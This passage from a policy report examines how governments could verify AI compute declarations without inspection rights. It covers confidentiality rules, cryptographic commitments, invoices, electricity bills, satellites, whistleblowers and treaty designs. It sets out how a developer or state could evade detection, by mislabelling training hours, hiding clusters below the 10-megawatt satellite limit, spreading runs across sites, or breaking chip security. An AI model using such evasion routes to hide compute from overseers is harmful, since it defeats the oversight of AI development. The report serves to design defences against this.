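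Countries use this freedom more than they once did. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) shows that countries kept 8% of reports for 2015 from the public, 35% of those for 2020, and 30% of those for 2025. The other member countries can still read these reports. But by late August 2026, only 70 of the 115 countries that owed a report for 2025 had sent one.

Published reports can also be vague. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026) found that seven countries with public reports always combine some of their small-arms figures, and that another 17 have switched from separate to combined figures at least once. If a country reports selling a total of 5,000 rifles to six buyers, none of the six can compare its own import figure with the seller's. A cloud company that reported a total of 900 million chip-hours for 12 unnamed customers would create the same problem,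 because the authority could not tell whether Developer A had used 216 million or 300 million.

A survey described by the Stimson Center (2025) found that some countries had reported privately by mistake, while others cited security or sensitive information. Of the countries that had filed a private report at least once, 19 had also sent a public report to the United Nations arms register for the same year. A compute form should therefore make the company select and justify each item it wants to keep secret, instead of offering one box that hides the whole report.

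The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal allowed people commenting on the rule to submit business secrets if they marked them, explained the legal basis for withholding them, and supplied a public version. The department could have required the same of companies in their reports.

The treaty has still made more information available. In its first year of reporting, 58 members gave figures on small arms, while 23 countries gave them to the UN register. Some members might not have agreed to report at all without the exemption.

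### How the chemical weapons inspectors keep secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires far more disclosure and has correspondingly detailed rules on secrecy. Countries declare relevant chemical activities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can send inspectors to factories. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organisation to request only the minimum information it needs and to share it only with staff who need it. As far as possible, staff must store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the factory.

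The OPCW treats information as confidential if the country supplying it says so, or if the OPCW's director-general expects that disclosure would cause damage. OPCW (2008) guidance gives the country the final decision on the level of secrecy. But under the policy that the OPCW (2017) reissued, a country must still demonstrate that it is complying with the convention and may not use secrecy to hide a violation. Other member countries also routinely receive its declarations. A compute law could similarly let Developer A mark its utilisation figure as secret while still requiring A to give it to the authority.

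Several of the OPCW's staff rules would suit an AI panel almost unchanged. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. The organisation notifies a country at least 30 days before an employee gains access to that country's confidential files. If there is a leak, the director-general investigates, can discipline the person responsible, and in serious cases can waive that person's immunity from prosecution. The organisation is not liable for the damage, though, and a developer whose valuable method had leaked would probably want compensation.

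The arrangement for documents is harder to replicate. An especially sensitive plan can stay locked up at the factory, where inspectors read it during a visit. In a scheme without inspection powers, outsiders can read a document kept by the developer only if the developer invites them in.

Rules that protect commercial secrets don't guarantee an industry's support. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The draft would have set up a new organisation and required it to work in the least intrusive way and request only necessary information. American drug companies still opposed routine visits because they feared losing secrets about their products and processes. In 2001 the US government rejected the draft, saying that it could put business secrets at risk and was unlikely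 to catch cheats.

American chemical manufacturers had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped work out its inspection rules. Drug companies may have felt they had more to lose from inspections, since a swab can carry away a valuable microbe. Model weights carry a similar risk, because one copy on a drive contains most of what the developer spent years building. Developers may therefore accept chip reports much more readily than tests that give outsiders direct access to a model.

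### Publishing less, or later

The simplest way to protect a figure is to publish it only as part of a total. Each developer sends its own number to the authority, which adds them up. But when there are few developers, outsiders may be able to work out the individual figures. Suppose three developers perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP between them in a quarter. If two later announce runs of 5 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26, anyone can subtract to find that the third, Developer A, performed 3.1 × 10^26. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding totals that have few contributors or one dominant contributor. So few developers exceed 10^26 FLOP that the authority might have to publish yearly world totals instead of quarterly national ones.

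Delaying publication of a figure is often better than combining it with others. A year after the run, the launch date is no longer secret, but researchers can still use the exact FLOP total to study whether thresholds work. The authority would receive the figure immediately, so the delay wouldn't weaken its early warning, but outsiders could not raise an alarm during the run.

Documents that can't leave the company need a secure reading room. The developer loads its logs onto an offline computer, and reviewers leave their phones outside. The reviewers search the files and run their calculations on that computer. The developer checks their notes for secrets before the notes leave the room, and the reviewers take their finding with them.

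The reviewers must be able to include cloud company B's invoices in their review, or they will see only one side of the transaction. They also need the right to say when a deletion has changed the meaning of their finding, because the developer could otherwise remove a criticism by calling it a secret. METR had this right in its investigation at OpenAI.

### Committing to a record without showing it

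A developer can also commit to the contents of a record now and reveal them later by using a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 with the common SHA-256 method). Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

Developer A would complete its record, add a long random number, and hash the two together. It would send the hash to the authority, which would publish it with the date. A would keep the record and the random number in its own files. If the panel opened a review eight months later, A would hand over both, and a reviewer would hash them again. If the result matched the published hash, the reviewer would know that A had not altered the record since sending the original hash.

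A long random number in the file makes it impossible in practice to guess the contents from the hash. Suppose the file contained only a two-digit FLOP total, a start date within one year and one of 20 likely cluster sizes. A rival could hash all 657,000 combinations on a laptop within seconds and see which one matched.

A hash proves that the record is unchanged, but not that it was true. Developer A could commit to a false total, or commit to two different records and later produce whichever suited it. The authority should therefore allow only one commitment for each numbered run and require A to log every correction separately. A hash can't restore a deleted file, so the law would still need to require A to keep the original.

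A refinement lets the company reveal one entry at a time. It hashes each entry with its own random number, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one is left. The authority publishes that last hash. To prove a single entry, the company shows the entry, its random number and one neighbouring hash from each level. The 13-entry sample record would need four neighbouring hashes, and a log of a million jobs only 20. A panel that checked 100 jobs from B's bills this way would learn nothing about the rest.

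Another kind of commitment allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. Suppose A splits its run among four cloud companies, each of which supplies 54 million chip-hours and sends the authority a commitment to that number. The authority can combine the four commitments, and A can prove that the hidden numbers add up to 216 million without revealing any one company's share. This could help where competition law stops the cloud companies from sharing customer data. It would not detect chip-hours supplied by a fifth company that sent no commitment.

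### From hashed records to hidden training runs

Commitments are more powerful when the evidence comes from the chips as well as the developer. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes building software into each chip that would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and receive hashes of the saved weights and the matching transcript.

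The inspectors and the developer would then check together, on a secure system, whether training according to the transcript would produce those weights. If it did, the inspectors could confirm facts such as the amount of compute without seeing the model or the data. Cryptography could in principle provide a mathematical proof of the whole run instead, but Shavit judged the available methods too inefficient for the largest models.

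Belfield describes a simpler check based on Shavit's work. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

Shavit presented a high-level design with unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use without the necessary security features, and owners might be unable to add them. The plan also needs inspectors with access to chips, which a light scheme would not have. Bernabei and colleagues would let chip software collect weight snapshots but not training data. That would reassure a developer only if the chip hashed the snapshots first, because the weights are the most valuable secret.

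Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) worked out more of the details in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One option is a small "trusted cluster" that both sides help to secure and use to repeat selected parts of a declared run. But someone might cheat by designing code or data to pass this partial test, and researchers still need ways to detect that. Baker and colleagues found that many of the tools had yet to be built or tested under attack, and that developers or states could probably get around the technical checks until there was substantial progress.

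Work in 2026 has not changed that assessment much, and the UN's scientific advisers still expected checks inside chips to take years. Ordinary hashing need not take as long, because companies already have the software.

| Method | What stays hidden | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined or delayed figures | A developer's current figures, from the public | Ready |
| Secure reading room | Documents, from everyone except reviewers | Ready if the developer agrees or the law requires it |
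| Hash of a record | The record, until a review | Ready |
| Revealing one entry at a time | All the other entries | Ready once companies agree on a format |
| Adding hidden totals | Each cloud company's share | Established mathematics, but needs software for compute reports |
| Repeating parts of a hidden run | The model and data | Research |
| Mathematical proof of a whole run | The model and data | Too slow for the largest models when Shavit wrote |

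### What secrecy costs

Every detail omitted from a report removes a possible check. An analyst who doesn't know the site can't compare the report with satellite images or local power use, and a cloud company can't tell whether the declared run matches its own bills without the start date.

Rounding also hides errors. In the earlier stock balance, a cloud company had 4,000 H100s missing from an expected 104,000. If it were allowed to report its stock as "between 50,000 and 150,000", the report would not show the gap. The same range would hide the 50,000-chip gap in the Megaspeed case if the expected total were 140,000 and the company had 90,000. Broad ranges may be suitable for the public, but the authority needs exact figures.

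A less obvious drawback of keeping figures from the public is that fewer people can check them. Anyone can search most CITES data on wildlife trade, so a university researcher may notice a suspicious shipment that officials have missed. If only ten officials can read the compute reports, they have to find every mistake themselves, and outsiders can't tell whether they are checking.

Under a sensible compromise, the authority would get the exact figures at once, only reviewers in a reading room would see methods and data, and FLOP totals would be published a year after each run. Each secrecy claim should have its own end date, because a launch plan stops being secret on launch day, while a training method may stay valuable for longer.

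Companies could also include a cryptographic hash of any information they withhold from a report. If Developer A withheld its list of cloud suppliers, reviewers could later use the hash to check that A had not changed the list. But the hash would not help a supplier notice before the review that A had left it off the list.

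## Checking reports without a right of inspection

A developer can send the authority false figures. Without a right to enter the data centre, the authority has to check those figures against other evidence, such as suppliers' invoices, electricity bills, satellite images and statements from employees. This works fairly well for compute that the developer has declared, but much less well for compute it has left out.

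### False descriptions and missing compute

Suppose Developer A reports one run of 216 million chip-hours on 100,000 H100s in Ohio. The report could misdescribe those hours, for example by listing some of the training as customer service. It could also describe them accurately but leave out a second data centre. Baker and colleagues built their 2025 framework on this distinction, which they adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA asks whether a country's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete.

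For declared compute, a checker has to confirm that the company did the work it described and that the work met any applicable rules. To rule out undeclared compute, the checker has to look for unreported jobs at known data centres and for unreported clusters. Many small groups of chips under one owner count as a cluster here, even if they are in different places.

A company that wants to cheat will choose whichever method is least likely to get it caught. Suppose an authority had a 90% chance of noticing a mislabelled job but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster. A well-informed cheat would hide a cluster, so the authority would catch it about 20% of the time. Raising the chance of noticing a mislabelled job to 99% would not change that.

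### Which checks work from outside

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of checking, each of which could in principle cover both declared and undeclared compute. They considered governments checking determined rivals, which is harder than checking a company, and projects that use thousands of chips for months. The last column below applies their analysis to a scheme without inspectors.

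| Layer | How it works | Can it work without entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of what it computed | Partly, but someone may need to check chips for tampering |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | No, unless the company lets others install and check them |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use or other physical signs of activity | No, for the same reason |
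| Whistleblower programme | Employees report violations through a safe channel | Yes, though it works better with the company's cooperation |
| Interviews | Officials question employees and compare their answers | Yes, if the employees are available |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Yes, even if the company refuses to cooperate |

Security features in chips could let an official check a chip's signature from an office, which makes them the most attractive technical option. But Baker and colleagues found that researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's chip security features in 2024. Manufacturers can sometimes fix a flaw with new software, but hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000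 each, the 2023 price that Baker and colleagues use, would cost $120 billion.

For now, a light scheme has to rely mainly on people, documents and images. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits and satellite images only as supplements, because a determined cheat could evade them. But evading them may expose the cheat in another way. For example, a company that hides an unusual building from satellites may need specialist contractors, whose employees could report it.

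### Sales records, invoices and accounts

Cross-matching is the cheapest way to find missing compute if the chips passed through an honest seller. Outsiders can already name the owners of about 78% of frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is still enough to fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

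Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the data centres in Epoch AI's public catalogue hold only about 15% of the chips. The other 17 million or so aren't necessarily hidden, since the catalogue covers only sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. A chip register with addresses would locate most of those chips without any investigation.

Financial accounts give reviewers another record of the same purchases. At $30,000 each, 10,000 undeclared H100s would cost $300 million, excluding the building that houses them. A start-up would struggle to hide that much in its accounts, but it would be only 0.6% of a $50 billion annual equipment budget. An auditor who could see individual payments would have a much better chance of finding the purchase than someone reading the annual report. A dishonest company could forge the documents, but its finance staff would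 then know about the fraud.

Accounts can also show that a declared use is implausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Developer A might similarly say that it used 50 million chip-hours to serve customers, worth $100 million at the earlier illustrative price of $2 an hour. If those customers paid only $10 million, reviewers would have a reason to ask about the rest of the compute. But Developer A might have many free users, so the accounts alone wouldn't show whether its claim was false.

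### Electricity and building permits

Electricity bills are a reasonable check on the size of a declared site. At 127 megawatts, Developer A's servers would use about 275 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. If the bill were for 600 gigawatt-hours, the company would need to explain the difference.

Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Cooling, networking and storage might add 20% or 30% to the servers' consumption. The difference between those assumptions is 27.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as another 10,000 H100s would use over the same period. Reviewers would need the site's efficiency records to narrow the range.

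To find undeclared sites, officials could search utilities' records for large, steady loads. But many other businesses use power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants can look similar on a bill. At one megawatt, a data centre looks much like a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. A data centre that generates its own electricity may not appear in the utility's records.

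Building permits can reveal a project before it uses any power. Epoch AI combines them with company documents and satellite images, but there appears to be no published estimate of how many sites permits alone would reveal. A permit may include the planned power and cooling capacity, but the owner can fill the building later or with different equipment.

### Satellite images and the ten-megawatt limit

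Officials can use satellite images to search for data centres in places where they can't get permits or electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Joshua Clymer's tests of an image classifier. The classifier found every data centre in his sample with more than 10 megawatts of power and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Cooling equipment is the main clue. A 10-megawatt data centre may have large cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square metres, whereas only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

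Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s. In the table below, the power and satellite columns follow their analysis, and the training times assume 40% utilisation.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | What a satellite might see | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days |
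| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | 29 days | about 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | about 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary cooling units | 8 years | 80 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At that rate, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month but need more than nine months to reach New York's threshold of 10^26. Satellites are therefore more useful for enforcing New York's threshold than the EU's, as long as each run stays at one site.

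Satellites are less useful for detecting training runs spread over several sites. Ten sites of 10,000 chips each could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month if they worked together efficiently. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected methods for training across separate sites to improve, and recommended tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The 2025 edition puts the power needed for 5,000 H100s at about six megawatts, probably too little to reveal a secret site.

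The limit of 10 megawatts is uncertain because it depends on one open study that missed only four sites. Intelligence agencies may have better images and methods, but the study did not test deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that active concealment could hide sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete Developer A's entire 90-day run.

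Images are more useful in combination with news reports, job advertisements and company announcements. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes an IAEA database that collects public material on nuclear activity twice a day. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking entries for their assigned countries. Krawec rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible, partly because independent researchers could build one without anyone's consent. It would mostly catch people who made little effort to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also predicts that public sources will work against open rule-breakers, but adds that AI research leaves few physical traces apart from its chips and data centres.

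### Employees and intelligence services

Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The GPT-4 figure leaves out Microsoft's staff, and the lists probably omit many of the people who built the data centres or bought the chips.

As a rough illustration, suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it and decides independently. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 64%. If only 10 know, it falls to about 18%. A careful company would also tell only people it trusted, so the true chance could be lower. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowing to become less reliable as AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know.

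Different employees can also expose different lies. A researcher may know that a training job appears in the report as customer service, but not know that the company owns another site. A purchasing manager may know about the site but not what its chips compute. Each needs to see the relevant part of the declaration to tell that it is false.

Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees on brief visits to an office secured by the authority. Each employee would check the claims related to their own work. If every visit lasted equally long, the employer would find it harder to tell who had reported something. The authority would not need to enter the data centre, but the company would have to agree to the visits.

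Employees also need protection from retaliation, and perhaps a financial reason to take the risk of reporting. Scher and colleagues point out that the EU's existing whistleblower protections cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information helps secure. Baker and colleagues put its awards for 2023 at $600 million. They suggest paying rewards only after independent confirmation, because rewards can also attract false accusations.

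Interviews may reveal a violation that no employee meant to report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends questioning researchers who could be doing prohibited work, and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors a right to interview a facility's staff. Without that right, officials would need employees to volunteer or the company to make them available. Conflicting accounts of the same month's work from two employees would be a useful warning, but a small, well-prepared group might give consistent false ones.

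Intelligence services can investigate without the company's help. Scher and colleagues recount that the IAEA demanded a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea after receiving intelligence from other governments. A compute authority that received similar evidence could question the company but not send inspectors. It might also struggle to convince other countries, because the government that supplied the evidence may not want to reveal how it got it.

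Governments could at least agree not to obstruct one another's satellites. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and several later arms agreements included this promise. Scher and colleagues propose similar wording for an AI treaty.

### Hired auditors and invited visitors

An outside auditor can find out things that satellite images and invoices don't show, because the company lets the auditor in. An auditor who checks a sample of job logs against the code and the resulting models has a good chance of finding mislabelled training. But the company still decides where the auditor may look, so Developer A's auditor could examine every chip the company has in Ohio and never learn about a second site.

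Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The top level is meant to detect active deception and includes short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and taking sample hardware apart. Brundage and colleagues say audits at the highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The auditors that AI companies agreed to hire under the White House accord don't have to meet any level on this scale. No published figure shows how often such audits catch a false report.

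Visits by invitation are a good way to check that declared chips exist. Suppose a visitor picks 100 of Developer A's 12,500 servers at random and asks to see each one. If 4% of the servers were missing, the visitor would have about a 98% chance of picking at least one missing server. If 1% were missing, the chance would be 63%. This check works only if the visitor chooses the servers and the developer has no time to borrow replacements. Even if all 100 servers were present, the developer could still have chips at an undeclared site.

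Video could make these visits cheaper. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that American export officials or accredited auditors check the location of exported chips by live video. The company would send documents in advance and connect through an approved platform on the scheduled day. The proposal cites cameras that UN inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq, and the IAEA's cameras in tamper-evident housings. Those cameras stayed in place between visits, so they offered much better evidence than a single scheduled video call would. The proposal treats video as one part of a wider system.

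A developer can also refuse an inspection, as a country can refuse an inquiry under CITES. Refusal is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since a company with valuable methods has a legitimate reason to exclude outsiders.

### Are declarations worth having without inspectors?

Critics can point out that most detailed proposals for AI treaties don't rely on declarations alone. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five include reports on the use of compute, and two have no measures for finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an authority can't find hidden sites, it monitors only the compute that owners choose to show.

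On this view, declarations could even do harm. Honest companies would pay for the paperwork and reveal their plans, while a dishonest rival filed tidy figures that left out half its chips. Officials might then wrongly conclude that the figures were complete.

Declarations may not deter cheating much either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists deterrence as one purpose of AI verification, but a company has little to fear if detection is unlikely and the penalty is small. With a 20% chance of discovery and a fine of $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of California's law, the expected cost of cheating would be $200,000, the price of renting Developer A's cluster for one hour. Lost contracts and a damaged reputation could cost far more, but nobody has measured how much they would deter false compute reports.

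The best reason to require declarations is that they make later discoveries easier to act on. Without a duty to report, a satellite image of an unfamiliar data centre shows only that the site exists. If owners must list their large sites, leaving one out is a breach, and officials can act on it without first proving what the chips there computed.

A false declaration also has to match other records. If Developer A conceals 10,000 purchased chips, it has to keep its reports consistent with the seller's delivery records, the utility's bills and its own accounts, possibly for years. More people have to know about the lie, and each record adds a chance of a mistake. Regular reports also build a baseline. If a later law created inspectors, they could compare their findings with years of signed figures instead of starting from the company's latest account.

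The IAEA's success is poor evidence that declarations would work alone, though supporters of declarations sometimes cite it. Krawec credits the agency with significant success in monitoring nuclear technology, but it can check declarations against its own inspection results, which a light compute scheme would not have.

### A careless firm, a mislabelled project and a secret programme

Suppose a company buys a start-up and forgets to report the start-up's 2,000 H100s. The omission matters because those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about five months. The chip seller's records still list them under the start-up's name, and the chip register shows an account with no report filed. A letter to the company would probably solve the problem within a week. Inspectors would add very little, because the company has no reason to hide the chips once somebody asks.

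A company that misclassifies its work is harder to catch. It could run 100,000 H100s all year and correctly report 876 million chip-hours, but label 10% of them as customer service when it used them for training. At 40% utilisation, the mislabelled hours would amount to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a run above New York's threshold. Because the chips are where the company says they are, the invoices, electricity bills and satellite images would match the report.

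Baker and colleagues think that power measurements might help to distinguish training from ordinary use, but the meters would have to be close to the chips. Revenue might justify a question if it looked too low for the amount of computing the company claimed to have used to serve customers. The most promising witnesses are an auditor with access to the job logs and an employee who worked on the hidden run. The declaration would help them because it commits the company to a specific claim that they can contradict. If neither came forward, the false label would probably go uncorrected.

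A state can hide a programme more easily than a company can, because it can control the customs office, the electricity supplier and the courts, and can imprison whistleblowers. Its own national authority would also send the report abroad. Other governments would have to rely on foreign chip sellers, satellites and their own intelligence services.

Suppose such a state put 30,000 smuggled H100s in several buildings, each below the 10-megawatt limit. Working together at 40% utilisation, the chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. They would be about 3% of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for. The state could accurately declare every other chip in the country.

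The critics are largely right about this case. A declaration might make the state's position more awkward if the programme were discovered, but a government that considered the programme vital would probably accept that risk. Another government deciding whether to restrain its own developers would be unwise to treat a clean report from this state as evidence that it had no such programme.

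## Running the scheme across countries and responding to breaches

A national authority can question companies on its own territory, but some of the records it needs are held abroad because chips are imported and developers rent computing power in other countries. If governments agreed to compare their figures, they could fill many of these gaps without giving anyone a right of inspection.

### The lightest workable form

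The outline below is original analysis and borrows from the wildlife convention CITES. Each national authority would collect records from its own companies and send a quarterly summary to a small international secretariat. The secretariat would compare the summaries and ask about any differences. If two governments couldn't settle a difference, a committee of independent experts would review the case and publish a recommendation. The committee would question the national authorities, which would deal with the companies themselves.

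| Sent to the secretariat | Kept at home |
|---|---|
| Chips held at the end of the quarter, by model | Serial numbers and addresses |
| Chips imported and exported, by model and partner country | Buyers' names and prices |
| Number of runs above 10^26 FLOP and their combined size | Developers' names, methods and data |
| Chip-hours rented to customers from each foreign country | Invoices and customer files |
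| Number of expert reviews, their outcomes and open mismatches | Full findings, job logs and test results |

Suppose one country reports exporting 40,000 H100s to a second, which reports importing 31,000. The secretariat asks both about the missing 9,000. The countries find that 6,000 were at sea when the quarter ended, but nobody can account for the other 3,000. The two authorities would then exchange the serial numbers of those 3,000 chips directly, without showing them to the other members.

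The figures for rented chip-hours would help authorities check training runs that cross borders. If Developer A divided its run equally among data centres in four countries, none of the four authorities would see a run above 10^26 FLOP. The secretariat could add up the hours rented to customers from A's home country and send the total to the authority there, which could compare it with A's report.

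If a country has only one large developer, the secretariat could withhold the national total from other members for a year. The design's main weakness is that a government may protect its own company. The committee could then check the government's answer only against other countries' figures.

### Designs with stronger powers

Belfield also begins with national reporting, but he expects international powers to grow over many years. In his plan, government AI safety institutes first test new models, then share data and methods, and international summits turn their common practice into standards. In the fourth step, monitoring, an International AI Agency would compare companies' published documents with their promises, national rules and independent findings, and might later try remote checks of chips. Trial inspections would follow, covering only the largest clusters, and might be limited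 to looking for tampering on randomly chosen racks. He puts inspections last because they are politically contentious. The IAEA, his main model, took 13 years from its founding to agree its standard inspection terms.

Belfield would back the agency with a separate Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A register for this purpose could start with reports from just six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

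*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, much as aviation and shipping bodies audit how well governments oversee airlines and ships. Its officials would therefore have less contact with developers. National rules could still be strict. In one version, governments would license developers, large models and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. The data centres would account for every chip they bought and report customers who were training frontier models. The international organisation would check that each country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them.

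Trager and colleagues chose this division mainly to protect secrets. An international inspector who examined the leading developers closely enough to judge their safety would probably learn their methods, and some countries might join hoping to obtain them. Countries too small to build a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their firms.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which a developer could continue work above a compute threshold only while the risks stayed acceptable. AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings, and governments would enforce a pause if an institute found the risk too high. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. The treaty would also allow routine inspections, as well as challenge inspections when cheating is suspected. An international body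 might carry out both kinds to reduce suspicion between governments.

Scholefield and colleagues want such strong powers because they take seriously the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, and because the harm would cross borders. But they based the treaty largely on existing practices, such as the security audits common in other dangerous industries. They consider customs and financial data the most feasible way to verify compliance, and special chip hardware the least feasible.

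The strictest of these designs is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban the largest training runs outright. Before a smaller but still substantial run, a government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, up to 20 times a year.

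Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these measures. They reject voluntary declarations because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Yet as written, their draft would let either country block an inspection of its own sites, because an Executive Council, initially just those two countries, must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data that the treaty's technical body collects, which they could check against their own intelligence.

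| Design | Reporting | Review | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest form | National summaries every quarter | Experts question national authorities | By invitation |
| Belfield | Companies report to governments | An agency compares companies' conduct with common standards | Trials at the largest clusters, as the last step |
| Trager and colleagues | Companies report to national regulators | An organisation judges each country's regulation | Normally left to national regulators |
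| Scholefield and colleagues | Cloud companies report customers' compute | Safety institutes test models and can trigger a pause | Routine and challenge inspections |
| Scher and colleagues | Governments report runs in advance and register chips | Inspectors approve or refuse each substantial run | Continuous access and challenge inspections |

A light scheme could borrow most easily from Trager and colleagues. The committee could test whether a national authority was doing its job, for example by choosing ten chips from a seller's export records and asking the authority to trace them. If the authority found all ten within a week, the committee would have some reason to trust it, but if it found only four, the committee would need to help it or question it more closely.

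### How the Montreal Protocol kept countries in

No government has tried any of these designs, so evidence on participation must come from other treaties. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is among the most encouraging examples. Its 198 parties include every member of the United Nations. The comparisons with compute here are this report's own analysis.

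Under Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol, each country reports how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported within nine months of the end of the year. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, not counting amounts that companies destroy or use up in making other chemicals. To add different chemicals together, the treaty weights each tonne by how much it damages the ozone layer. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one, and a tonne of halon-1301 counts as ten. H100-equivalents similarly make it possible to add different chips together. The reporting deadline for training runs would need to be much shorter than nine months.

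Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol requires each country to license imports and exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, so both governments should have a record of a legal shipment. Article 4 restricts trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the original group of chemicals from them in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers among members. The treaty exempts non-members that follow its rules and supply the data to prove it.

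That exception would be useful for Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips but is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest a formal arrangement outside the treaty and note that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Trager and colleagues also propose that certified countries refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones. The Montreal Protocol's experience suggests this penalty would be hard to enforce. Its members considered a similar ban on products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but can't easily tell whether a factory used them to clean a circuit board. It would be at least as hard to tell whether engineers had designed a car with help from an uncertified model, whereas limits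 on chip exports are much easier to apply.

When a country falls behind on its obligations, the secretariat first asks it for an explanation, normally due within three months. The case then goes to an Implementation Committee of ten member governments. A country can also report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and can't. The committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, so the protocol has worked without a general right of inspection.

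The committee usually works out a plan with dated targets, and a country that keeps to its plan remains in good standing. If it doesn't, the members may ask exporters to stop supplying the chemical concerned. The treaty's list of responses begins with help, including help with collecting data, followed by cautions and then by suspending rights such as trade and funding.

Russia tested this approach in 1995, when it announced that it could not meet the deadline for ending production. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and international funding helped it close the factories that made them, a process it completed by the end of 2000. Developing countries have their own Multilateral Fund, to which donors agreed to give $965 million for 2024–2026. The fund also pays for the national offices that collect the data. A compute scheme would cost far less, but a government would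 still be more likely to send good figures if somebody paid for the people who compile them.

In January 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel reported that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances. That is strong evidence that the Montreal Protocol as a whole has worked, but not that every country's reports were accurate. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned substances, had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. A study the next year traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and emissions fell again.

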